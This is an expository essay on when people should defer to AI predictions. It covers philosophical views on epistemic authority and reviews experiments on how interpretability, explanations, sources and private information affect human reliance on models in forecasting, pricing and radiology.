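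The weighting formula shows when the planner should leave her own forecast out. Suppose she looks at the same sales as the machine but reads them less well, so her forecast is in effect the machine's plus some random error of her own. Then the correlation between their errors equals the spread of the machine's errors divided by the spread of hers, or 0.6. At that correlation, the best weight for her forecast is zero.

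The news about the rival shop doesn't fit this description, because the machine never received it and so can't have evaluated it. Grundmann assumes that an expert has typically considered all the relevant evidence, including whatever the layperson has. That assumption is often reasonable for a human specialist, who can ask questions, but often false for a software forecast. With software it is easy to check, because the company can list a model's inputs even when nobody can follow how the model uses them.

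Shared evidence isn't quite enough to justify preemption either. Two doctors can look at the same scan and make unrelated mistakes, so the weaker doctor's reading may still be useful. Preemption depends on whether her reading adds information once she knows the better doctor's.

Jennifer Lackey objects that preemptionists cannot reject an absurd answer. If your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you should doubt the doctor. Grundmann replies that an expert's judgment preempts only reasons from the expert's own domain. General knowledge still counts, so the planner could reject a forecast of 30,000 bags for a shop that can hold 200. He also points out that truths can seem absurd. If you lengthened a rope around the equator by 12 metres, it would hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, although most people would guess close to zero. He is right that surprise alone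 is a poor reason to overrule a source. But it is hard to separate domain-specific reasons from general ones for a demand forecast, because knowing about shops is most of the expertise.

### Whether a machine can be an authority

Lange uses the term "artificial epistemic authority", which he takes from Rico Hauswald, for an AI system that plays roughly the role of a human expert whose word people accept. "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and belief. Lange adopts Jäger's definition, which makes authority relative to a person, a subject and a time. An authority must be in a much better position than you to find the truth, you must correctly believe this, and it must be able and prepared to help you. An image classifier could therefore be an authority for a trainee but not for a specialist.

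Some philosophers think an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons, which would exclude most machines. Lange and Hauswald think authority depends on superior reliability. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Mizrahi replies to Hauswald that large language models can't be authorities if they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), deny that high accuracy makes a system an expert. According to *New Publication*, a notice from their institute, IBME, they allow AI a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

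These objections matter for deciding who should be held responsible for a mistake, but they don't much affect the track-record argument. Nobody holds a thermometer responsible for its readings, yet it detects a fever more accurately than a hand on the forehead. If the argument for replacing your reasons fails, the cause is how errors combine, which would be the same even if the machine had beliefs.

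### Lange's total-evidence view

Lange argues that an AI's prediction should not preempt, or replace, the user's own reasons. Users may assume that an opaque system has already taken their reasons into account. They may also find it hard to notice when the system is misleading them, because its answers carry no sign of uncertainty. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained prediction gets no other reasoning in exchange. The worry about uncertainty is overstated for systems that report a probability with each answer, though a high probability can also mislead.

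His alternative is a total-evidence view, on which the machine's output is one reason among others, often a weighty one, and the user combines it with her own. He turns this into a rule for deciding whether to believe something. The user should withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- **Signs of unreliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
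- **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- **Novel evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

"Otherwise", the rule ends, the user defers.

That last step brings the view much closer to preemption than its name suggests. Suppose none of the four situations applies, and the doctor has read the same scan as the classifier and reached a different conclusion. By Lange's general definition, she should weigh her reading against the classifier's answer, but under his rule she should defer because the classifier did consider the scan. A preemptionist would also advise her to defer. If her errors are independent of the classifier's, deferring discards some of the information that a total-evidence view is supposed to keep.

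Some preemptionists also hold views closer to Lange's. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a version of preemption that lets people disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. Someone who holds this version could probably accept most, perhaps all, of Lange's list.

Lange's user, by contrast, must keep checking for the four situations, so she has to stay competent. He counts this as protection against losing expertise, and as a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values. Both benefits depend on people actually checking. A doctor who has deferred 500 times without incident may not check carefully the next time. Lange also grants a system authority only if it has sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to detect problems. He thinks few current systems will easily meet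 these requirements, although some narrow medical-imaging systems come close. His advice to defer by default therefore doesn't yet apply to most products on sale.

### A classifier that contradicts a risk score

Suppose a doctor is looking at a scan that shows a small growth in a patient's lung. An opaque classifier labels the growth benign. A published risk score, which adds points for age, smoking history and the size of the growth, rates the patient as high risk. The doctor has read the scan herself and finds the growth suspicious. Suppose also that across 1,000 past patients with known outcomes, the classifier was right 80% of the time, the score 70% and the doctor 70%.

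A strict preemptionist believes the classifier because it has the best record, and gives no weight to the doctor's reading or the score. A preemptionist who follows Grundmann can make exceptions for non-medical reasons, such as another patient's name on the scan. He should also hesitate if the classifier never received the smoking history, because its prediction can't have taken that history into account.

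On Lange's view, much depends on how the doctor categorizes the score. To count as a conflicting authority, the score would have to be about as reliable as the classifier, which is doubtful given that its accuracy is 70% and the classifier's is 80%. The score is also no more accurate than the doctor, so by Jäger's definition it isn't an authority for her. A better-validated score might be one. She would then have two conflicting authorities and a reason to withhold deference, but no guidance about which to believe.

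A less reliable score can still change the answer when it is used as evidence. If all three sources make independent errors, the doctor and the score will both be right for about 490 of the 1,000 patients and both wrong for about 90. The classifier will contradict them in about 98 of the cases where they are right and about 72 of the cases where they are wrong. So when it contradicts both, it is right only 42% of the time, even though it is the most accurate of the three overall.

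This result can reverse if the doctor and the score make more of the same mistakes. The doctor may have learned to read scans with the same risk factors in mind, or may have seen the score before she looked. Suppose she and the score are both wrong about 150 patients instead of 90, while each is still right as often as before. They are then both right about 550. The classifier contradicts them correctly in 120 cases and incorrectly in 110, so it is right 52% of the time. Once their shared errors pass about 133 patients, the classifier is more likely to be right than wrong when it contradicts them both. A doctor who wants her reading to count as independent evidence should write it down before she sees the score. Her clinic should also check how often the classifier was right in past cases with exactly this pattern, since a classifier may be more reliable when it reports cancer than when it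 rules it out.

She can also use the score to check the classifier. She can see that most of the points came from forty years of heavy smoking, and she can find out whether the classifier uses smoking history. If it doesn't, she has novel evidence in Lange's sense and a specific reason to doubt the benign label for this patient. If it does, she has learned little new from the score. She may also find that someone entered the growth as 22 millimetres when it measures 12, in which case the score's warning no longer holds and the classifier's answer looks better.

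Checking seems the best first use of the score, because it helps her decide whether to count the score as separate evidence. She can then treat its total as evidence, giving it less weight the more it overlaps with her own reading. "Conflicting authority" is the least useful of the three labels, since it stops her from deferring but doesn't help her decide what to do next. In this case she would probably order another test whichever view she held, since even a preemptionist who trusts the classifier's 80% record would still see around a one in five chance of cancer.

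### Deferring to a source that doubts itself

So far the sources have given unqualified answers, but a good source is often uncertain about its own reliability. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest and show that the usual theory of deference fails for them. That theory relies on Reflection, the principle that you should adopt an expert's opinions once you know what they are. Suppose a radiologist gives a 70% chance that she is the best-informed reader of a scan and 30% that a colleague is. If you assume that she is the best-informed reader, you should be 100% sure of it, so you can't also copy all her opinions, which would leave you only 70% sure.

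A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too permissive. For example, a source might always give a 20% chance to whichever of two possibilities is true. Someone who gives each possibility 50% can satisfy the repaired principle with this source, even though betting on the possibility it rates more likely would always lose.

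Their own proposal is that you defer to a source when you would rather have any decision made with its probabilities than with yours. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting its estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. It is also equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For any quantity $X$ and any level $t$,

$$\text{your estimate of } X, \text{ given that the source's estimate is at least } t, \text{ is at least } t$$

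This lets a person defer to a source whose predictions include stated uncertainty, and it requires more than a good hit rate. Suppose a classifier gives a 5% chance of cancer to a group of patients of whom 15% have it. If the question is only whether cancer is more likely than not, the classifier gives the right answer for the group. But a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk exceeds 10% shouldn't defer to it if her own estimate for these patients is close to 15%.

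Dorst and colleagues also allow for deferring on some questions but not others. You can trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather without asking them whether to throw out last week's bananas. *Local Trust*, a post on the same theory, gives the example of a weather service that starts forecasting Nvidia's share price. This idea of limited deference is a more precise version of Lange's worry about domain mismatch.

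None of this is preemption, although both views use the word "defer". Dorst and colleagues compare using the source's probabilities with using those you had before hearing from it. The doctor may prefer the classifier's probabilities to her own and still do better by combining them once she has seen both.

### Whether synergy is evidence of reliability

A patient can't assess the scan, the score or the classifier. Unlike the doctor, he has to decide whether to accept the conclusion the doctor reaches with their help. Ferrario and colleagues argue that he is justified in accepting it if the whole process, meaning the doctor, the machine and how they work together, is reliable for that task. A record of synergy is evidence of this reliability, because it suggests that leaving out either the doctor or the machine would have made the process less reliable.

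The paper doesn't treat synergy as necessary or sufficient for reliability. Nobody can beat a perfect machine, so a doctor who always copied one would be part of a reliable process with no synergy. As evidence of reliability beyond accuracy, the paper considers whether the process meets the scientific standards of its field and whether the institution trains its staff, audits errors and tracks software updates. In one example, a forensic examiner and a speaker-recognition tool usually agree, and combining their judgments helps only a little. Each extra round of checking delays cases, so the laboratory rightly relies on validated limits and peer review instead of pursuing synergy. In another, a student makes his use of an unreliable language model somewhat more reliable by checking its steps against his textbooks.

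Under this approach, a good record of past synergy gives the patient a reason to accept the doctor's conclusion before the truth about his case is known. The record is less useful to the doctor, because she can't tell from it whether the current disagreement is one of the cases where she should overrule the classifier.

A track record can, however, help a clinic choose between always following the machine (strict preemption) and having doctors weigh its answer themselves, at least as the clinic's own staff would practise them. Always following the machine gives the same accuracy as the machine alone, so the clinic can compare that figure with its doctors' accuracy when they use the machine's answer as one input. In the studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, strict preemption would have served patients better for heart traces, where clinicians using the machine did worse than the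 machine alone. For spinal X-rays, it would have produced 10 fewer correct answers in every 100. A clinic would have to repeat the comparison after each major software update, because the old record would come from a different process.

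## Experiments that show or hide how a model works

The planner and the doctor both used a readable model to check an unreadable one. This is useful only if seeing how a model works makes people better at noticing when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same predictions and varying how much of the model they can see.

### Pricing apartments with the same model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. They had help from a linear regression, which is a weighted sum fitted to past sales. Its simplest version used two features:

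$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

A longer version kept these weights and added six features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. Each version accounted for 82% of the variation in prices. Rounded to the nearest $100,000, their predictions were identical for all the ordinary apartments in the test.

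The researchers randomly assigned people to a version of the model with its weights either visible or hidden. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Since the groups differed only in what the screen showed about the model, any systematic difference in their behaviour must come from the display. A company that replaces a readable model with a more accurate unreadable one can't attribute a change in its staff's behaviour to the display in this way, because they may be responding to the accuracy.

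But the hidden model was still an explicit one, like the vendor's secret formula. These experiments therefore test the effect of disclosure, and are weaker evidence of how people treat a pattern-based prediction that nobody could follow even with the model disclosed.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About a fifth worked without a model. Everyone practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then priced twelve more without feedback. For each of the twelve, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

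People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. Their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than the other groups', a large difference. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people followed the hidden eight-feature model. They reported more confidence in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this did not recur in the second experiment. People with any of the models priced ordinary apartments better than people without one, though they would have done better still by copying the model every time.

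The last two apartments were chosen to mislead people who relied on the model. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 is for the second and third bathrooms. Every group with a model gave a higher average price than people without one. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its prediction than people who couldn't, by about $37,000 going by the published statistics. This gap is small relative to a prediction of $1.5 million, but it is the opposite of what advocates of transparency would expect.

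The other trap was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula predicted $1,190,000. The display didn't significantly affect how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that people who saw the weights made larger errors on the price. These results are hard to reconcile, so the three-bathroom apartment provides better evidence, even though it has no true price.

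The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. As before, seeing the two-feature formula made its predictions easier to guess but didn't make people follow them more closely on ordinary apartments. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed about $6,700 closer to a prediction of roughly $150,000 than people who didn't. Relative to the price, this gap was almost twice as large as in the first experiment.

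In both experiments, people who saw the visible eight-feature model were the worst at guessing its predictions for ordinary apartments, strayed furthest from those predictions and made the largest pricing errors. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. One possible reason for the result is that the model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to correct for overlap with the number of bedrooms, and people may have taken this for a mistake.

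### How far people moved towards the model

The third experiment measured weight of advice. A thousand people first priced all twelve apartments without knowing that a model existed. They then saw each apartment again with the model's prediction and could revise their estimate. The visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model received similar weight, with no significant difference (p = 0.21). Another group saw the hidden model's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and gave them about the same weight.

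The visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model differ in both the number of features and whether the weights are visible, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of visibility. An analysis of all four displays found that visibility affected the weight of advice (p = 0.001), and the signs of the reported statistics imply that people gave visible models more weight. In the first experiment, however, people strayed slightly further from visible models on ordinary apartments. These results do not settle whether showing a model's workings makes people follow it more in ordinary cases. At the handbag company, employees overruled the interpretable model more often than the black box.

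In a pilot for the third experiment, people gave a first estimate of each apartment's price just before they saw the model's prediction for it. Unexpectedly, people who could see the two-feature formula gave first estimates that were already closer to the model's predictions. They had probably learned how much the formula added to the price for each bathroom and square foot, and were using it themselves. The researchers moved all the first estimates to the start of the experiment to prevent this.

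Learning the formula helps someone new to pricing apartments, but it is a drawback for a planner whose estimate is supposed to be a separate source. If she works beside the three-week sales average for months and starts to estimate sales the same way, her errors will correlate more with the average's.

### Why visible weights made mistakes harder to catch

In the third experiment, people who could see the weights were no worse at correcting the model on the two odd apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two explanations for the change.

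One explanation is anchoring, people's tendency to make estimates close to a number in front of them. In the first two experiments, people gave their final price while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who knew the formula could guess that it would give a very high price for three bathrooms, so the number they were looking at was very high. Those who didn't know it apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout. Their guesses of its prediction were too low, which helped them when they gave their final price. In the third experiment, everyone instead saw the price they had originally given the apartment.

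The other explanation is information overload. A screen full of weights and sums may distract people from the apartment itself, so they don't notice that it has more bathrooms than bedrooms. In the third experiment, participants had studied every apartment before any model appeared.

The fourth experiment was designed to separate the two. Its 800 participants used only the two-feature model and didn't have to guess its predictions, which removed that anchor. They priced the three-bathroom apartment from before and an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the formula values at $1,140,000. Half of them also saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

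Without the message, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's excessive predictions, as before, by about 0.35 standard deviations for each apartment. So anchoring on a guess of the model's prediction can't be the whole explanation. The message moved people away from the predictions by about the same amount. With the message, the difference between people who saw the weights and people who didn't disappeared for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, it fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the message removed it completely.

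These results fit the overload explanation, but two weights and a constant are not much information. The formula may instead give people a reason to accept the high price, namely that each bathroom adds $350,000 and this apartment has three. A message that prompts them to look at the apartment again would help in either case.

If overload is the problem, the planner's software could hide the model's workings until she asks for them, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest. But if the formula persuades people, hiding it only delays the problem. Their other suggestions, warning about unusual inputs and asking people for their own estimate first, make sense under both explanations. The researchers already knew which apartments were odd, but a working system would have to detect unusual inputs itself.

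The experimenters could predict this error because they could read the model's formula. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overprices a small apartment with three bathrooms, and they designed test cases around that weakness. Finding it in a black box would have taken much more testing. Showing how a model works can therefore help an analyst look for faults in advance, even if it distracts someone pricing one apartment after another. A company could let its analysts study the model and write warnings, and show its planners only the warnings.

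It is unclear whether professionals would make the same mistakes. The participants were members of the public who earned between $1 and $2.50 regardless of how well they did, and they finished in one sitting. An estate agent might notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment whatever else was on the screen. The planner also sees actual sales every week, so over several months she could learn where a model tends to fail, whereas the participants got no feedback after the practice round.

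### What leads people to override a model

Researchers can't tell from numbers alone why someone kept or abandoned a prediction. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they used a model's predictions. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees fitted to data. Unlike the apartment formula, it is pattern-based, so any explanation of its predictions is post hoc.

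Half the participants used census data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. Each participant answered 16 cases alone, then answered the same 16 with the model's prediction and an explanation. The researchers deliberately included many of the model's mistakes, so the model was right on only 10 of the 16 cases (62.5%).

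For eight of the cases, participants saw a feature-based explanation, which estimates how much each input pushed the prediction up or down. These estimates appeared as bars beside the census data or as coloured words in the biography. For the other eight, participants saw an example-based explanation, which showed the two most similar training cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

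Chen and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition that led people to override the model:

- Intuition about the outcome. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
- Intuition about the features. Some participants thought that age should count for more than education, for example, and distrusted a prediction that weighted them differently.
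- Intuition about the limits of AI. Participants suspected bias when gender had a large weight, or doubted that the model could handle a biography in an unusual format.

None of these guarantees that people are right to override the model. In a few cases, people abandoned a correct answer that the model had also given, mostly because they disagreed with a detail in the explanation.

People working alone averaged 61% accuracy on the income task and 60% on the biography task. With feature-based explanations, they averaged 61% and 64%. With example-based explanations, they averaged 71% on both, which amounts to synergy. The table combines the two tasks, using Chen and colleagues' counts.

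| Person's first answer | Model's prediction | Final answer right, with feature weights | Final answer right, with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 (94%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
| Wrong | Right | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Similar cases helped most when the model was wrong. The think-aloud comments suggest this was partly because people could read the case before turning to the similar ones, whereas the highlighted words in the biography drew their eyes before they had formed an opinion. One participant said the highlights made them "think less". Of the ten people who switched from a correct answer about a biography to the model's wrong one, four did so even though they disagreed with the explanation.

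The larger reason seems to be that the examples showed how the model had done on similar cases. When the model was wrong and had also been wrong on both examples, people gave the right answer in 20 of 23 cases. In the other 55 cases where the model was wrong, they did so in only 14 (25%), close to the 21% they achieved with feature weights. In 130 cases where the model was right, it had never been wrong on both examples. People noticed this signal and used it well, though it was probably this reliable partly by luck and would be weaker in daily use.

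The examples did more than explain the prediction, because the true answers to similar cases are evidence of how reliable the model is. Even an ideal decision-maker might not have been able to work out that reliability from the current case and its prediction. A planner could get the same kind of help if the screen showed the two past weeks most like next week, with the learned model's forecast and the store's actual sales for each.

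The evidence is limited, and Chen and colleagues call their own statistics exploratory. Most participants were experienced with machine learning, and thinking aloud probably made them more careful than usual. Nobody saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feature weights from the effect of the prediction itself.

### Similar cases without the answers

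*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) included the missing comparison. In the study, 274 people from Mechanical Turk and a university identified birds in 12 photographs. Each person answered, saw a suggestion from a neural network image classifier, and could then change their answer. The classifier was right on 7 of the 12 photographs.

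One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw the parts of the photograph that mattered most to the classifier, and a third saw the two most similar photographs from its training data. A fourth group saw those two photographs with the important parts highlighted. The similar photographs were not labeled with the true species or the classifier's answer.

The last two columns below cover cases where the person and the classifier disagreed and one of them was right. They correspond to the stricter definition of appropriate reliance that Ferrario and colleagues use.

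| Explanation | First answers right | Final answers right | Switched to the classifier when it was right | Kept a right answer when the classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlighted features | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both combined | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

None of the explanations improved on the classifier's suggestion alone. People who saw similar photographs were more willing to adopt the classifier's answer than people who saw highlighted features, but they were also more willing to abandon their own correct answer than people who saw no explanation. Combining the two styles did no better than showing similar photographs alone. On average, every group achieved synergy, including the one that saw no explanation.

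In a second part of the experiment, people tried to guess the classifier's answer for a new photograph from the explanation alone. When the classifier was wrong, people with good examples guessed its answer correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people with good highlighting. As with the apartments, the display that made the model easiest to predict didn't make its mistakes easier to catch.

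This is the opposite of what happened with similar cases in the study by Chen and colleagues. The simplest explanation is that Casolin and colleagues left out the labels, to give the highlighted and example-based explanations roughly equal information. Two photographs that look like the bird in question make the classifier's suggestion seem plausible, but without labels people can't see whether the classifier got those two right. Leaving out the labels made the comparison of styles fairer, but it removed what had probably helped people most.

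The studies also differ in other ways, including the task and the participants, so a direct test would have to show people the same similar cases with and without their true answers. The stakes might matter too. Casolin and colleagues paid the Mechanical Turk participants five cents for each correct final answer, which gave them little reason to study a difficult photograph for long.

### Reasons written by language models

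A language model usually gives reasons for its answer without being asked. These reasons are post-hoc explanations, though they read like the reasoning behind the answer. This is certain in the two studies below, because the researchers chose the answer before asking the model to explain or defend it.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared how well people's judgments and the models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Across the main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers calculated a model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible responses, which users don't normally see.

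Models and people were both scored on the chance that they gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

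In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, a long explanation typically had 115 words and a short one 34. People were more confident in an answer that began "I am sure" than in one that began "I am not sure", which is reasonable. But they were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, which didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of confidence, a difference too small to mean much.

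The researchers then found that people judged the answers' reliability better in the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. But on multiple-choice questions, where people also had to choose an answer themselves, their accuracy did not improve. Most of them lacked the expertise to do better than the model. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Someone who doubts one of four options also still has to choose among the other three, whereas a yes-or-no question leaves only one alternative. An accurate warning that the model is unsure is probably more useful to a doctor who can order another test than to a layperson who has to answer immediately.

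Other additions to an answer may help people judge it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT. They looked for sources and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself. The researchers then tested such features on 308 people, using answers GPT-4o had written in 2024.

Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The model's answer was right on four and wrong on four. It came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched the model's.

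| Added to the answer | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

With nothing added, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This was because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot got right, so most people already leaned towards the wrong answer.

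Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, people rated the justification at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so they apparently couldn't tell a sound justification from an unsound one. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. This fits the argument that helping people check an answer is more useful than explaining the reasoning behind it. But people opened a source in only 22% to 28% of cases, and some said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The sources in the experiment were real and relevant, but invented or irrelevant ones might do harm.

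People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was none. This happened in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, where the facts given didn't support the conclusion. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. This evidence is weaker than the results for explanations and sources, because the researchers didn't assign contradictions at random, and the three questions may have differed in other ways. Readers also don't get this cue when a wrong explanation is consistent.

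Whether explanations make people more or less accurate overall depends on how often the model is right, so the overreliance figures alone don't show that explanations reduce accuracy. In the experiment, the model was right half the time, and people's average accuracy was 45% with nothing added, 48% with explanations, 53% with sources and 52% with both. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, these figures would be 63%, 72%, 69% and 74% respectively. Sources alone would be the best choice for a model that is right less than about 57% of the time, and explanations with sources would be best for a more accurate one.

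The projection is rough because people might check sources less often if they rarely found a mistake. And on questions like these, where most people's hunches are wrong, someone who just copied the more accurate model would get 90% right, no matter what appeared beside the answer.

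## Experiments on how people weigh a machine's prediction against their own judgement

Copying the machine's prediction may stop being the best policy once a person has information that the machine lacks. The planner may have news about a rival shop, for example, or a radiologist may have read a patient's notes when the software uses only the X-ray. In experiments on both kinds of work, people considered the machine's prediction but combined it badly with what they knew.

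### The same weight for every product

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) describe a habit they call naive advice weighting. A person averages her own prediction with the algorithm's and uses the same weight every time, whether or not she has useful private information.

Suppose the planner must forecast next week's sales of two bags, a black work bag and a red beach bag. The machine predicts 30 sales of each. From past sales alone, the planner would expect 24 of each, because she is worse than the machine at forecasting from them. But she has heard that a law school near the store is holding a careers fair, which she expects to add 10 sales of the black bag. She has no extra information about the red bag. Suppose also that she is right about the fair and the machine is right about everything else.

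| | Black bag | Red bag |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's forecast | 30 | 30 |
| Planner's own forecast | 34 | 24 |
| Equal average of the two | 32 | 27 |
| Machine's forecast plus her private information | 40 | 30 |
| Actual sales | 40 | 30 |

If she weights the machine's forecast and her own equally, the result is 8 too low for the black bag and 3 too low for the red one. She moves only 2 bags away from the machine's forecast where she has news, and 3 where she has none. Giving the machine more weight on both bags would improve her forecast for the red bag but worsen it for the black one. No average of the machine's 30 and her own 34 for the black bag can reach 40. Her own forecast combines useful news with a poor reading of past sales, and averaging reduces the effect of the news while keeping some of the error from the poor reading.

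A constant weight is sometimes right. In the earlier example, 0.74 was the best weight because the planner and the machine were each as reliable one week as the next. Here the machine's prediction doesn't account for the careers fair, so it should get less weight for the black bag than for the red one.

In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, which raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%.

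### Telling people what the machine already knows

People may use a constant weight because they can't tell whether the machine has already taken their information into account. If the planner doesn't know whether the machine's data includes the careers fair, adding 10 bags risks counting the fair twice, so choosing a number halfway between the machine's prediction and their own is an understandable compromise.

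In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told users which features the algorithm used, an approach called feature transparency. This helped people decide when and how to depart from the algorithm, and reduced prediction error by 25%. It worked even when the algorithm was a black box.

This result is more encouraging than those from the apartment experiments, where seeing a model's weights made some mistakes harder to catch. Listing a model's inputs and showing its weights help with different tasks. A planner who sees "past sales, price, national holidays" can tell that the model leaves out the careers fair, so she should adjust for it, and that it already includes a holiday she was about to add. She would learn more about the model from its weights, but she doesn't need them for this decision.

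A list can still mislead her if it is too coarse. Suppose it includes "local events", but the calendar behind that entry covers only concerts and sports. She might then leave out the careers fair, thinking that the machine's prediction already accounts for it. A company that adopts this remedy should let planners look up which events are in the machine's data for the week they are planning.

In the third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested an intervention designed to stop people averaging, so that they would use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm. It reduced prediction error by 34%. Undoing the 20% to 61% rise in error from naive advice weighting would take a cut of 17% to 38%. The two remedies may therefore remove much of that added error, though this comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments.

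A company could also change what it asks people to enter. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking only for an adjustment based on information the algorithm doesn't have. If asked only for an adjustment, the planner in the example would enter "+10" for the black bag instead of "34", and "0" for the red bag instead of "24".

The paper proves that asking for an adjustment leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a forecast when people make random errors, and that the two questions work equally well when people are perfectly consistent. The likely reason is that software could learn how a consistent planner reads past sales and subtract that from her forecast, leaving the effect of the fair. It can't do this if she estimates 24 from the same sales one day and 28 the next. The advantage of asking for an adjustment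 grows with the random error in how people use data the algorithm also has, and shrinks with the random error in how they use their private information. For example, if the planner's guess about the fair could be anything from 2 to 20, asking for it separately helps less. Controlled experiments with students and Mechanical Turk workers supported these predictions.

The experts at the drug company also adjusted a model's forecasts, and often made them worse by giving their own contribution too much weight. So a box labelled "adjustment" probably isn't enough. The instruction to enter only information the machine doesn't have seems to be the important part, and managers would have to check that planners follow it.

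### Radiologists, an algorithm and the patient's history

Online participants predicting demand have little experience of the task, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists, who diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. The study used CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which estimates the probability of each of several conditions from the image alone.

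Radiologists normally also have the patient's clinical history, which here meant the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood, and knowing whether the patient has had a persistent cough helps to tell them apart. The history is private information, like the planner's careers fair.

The experiment had four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the clinical history, and with both. Agarwal and colleagues used three designs to assign the conditions.

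- In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and saw no patient twice.
- In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients in all four conditions, spread over four sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings.
- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

The first design avoids any influence from remembered cases. The other two let the researchers compare the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI.

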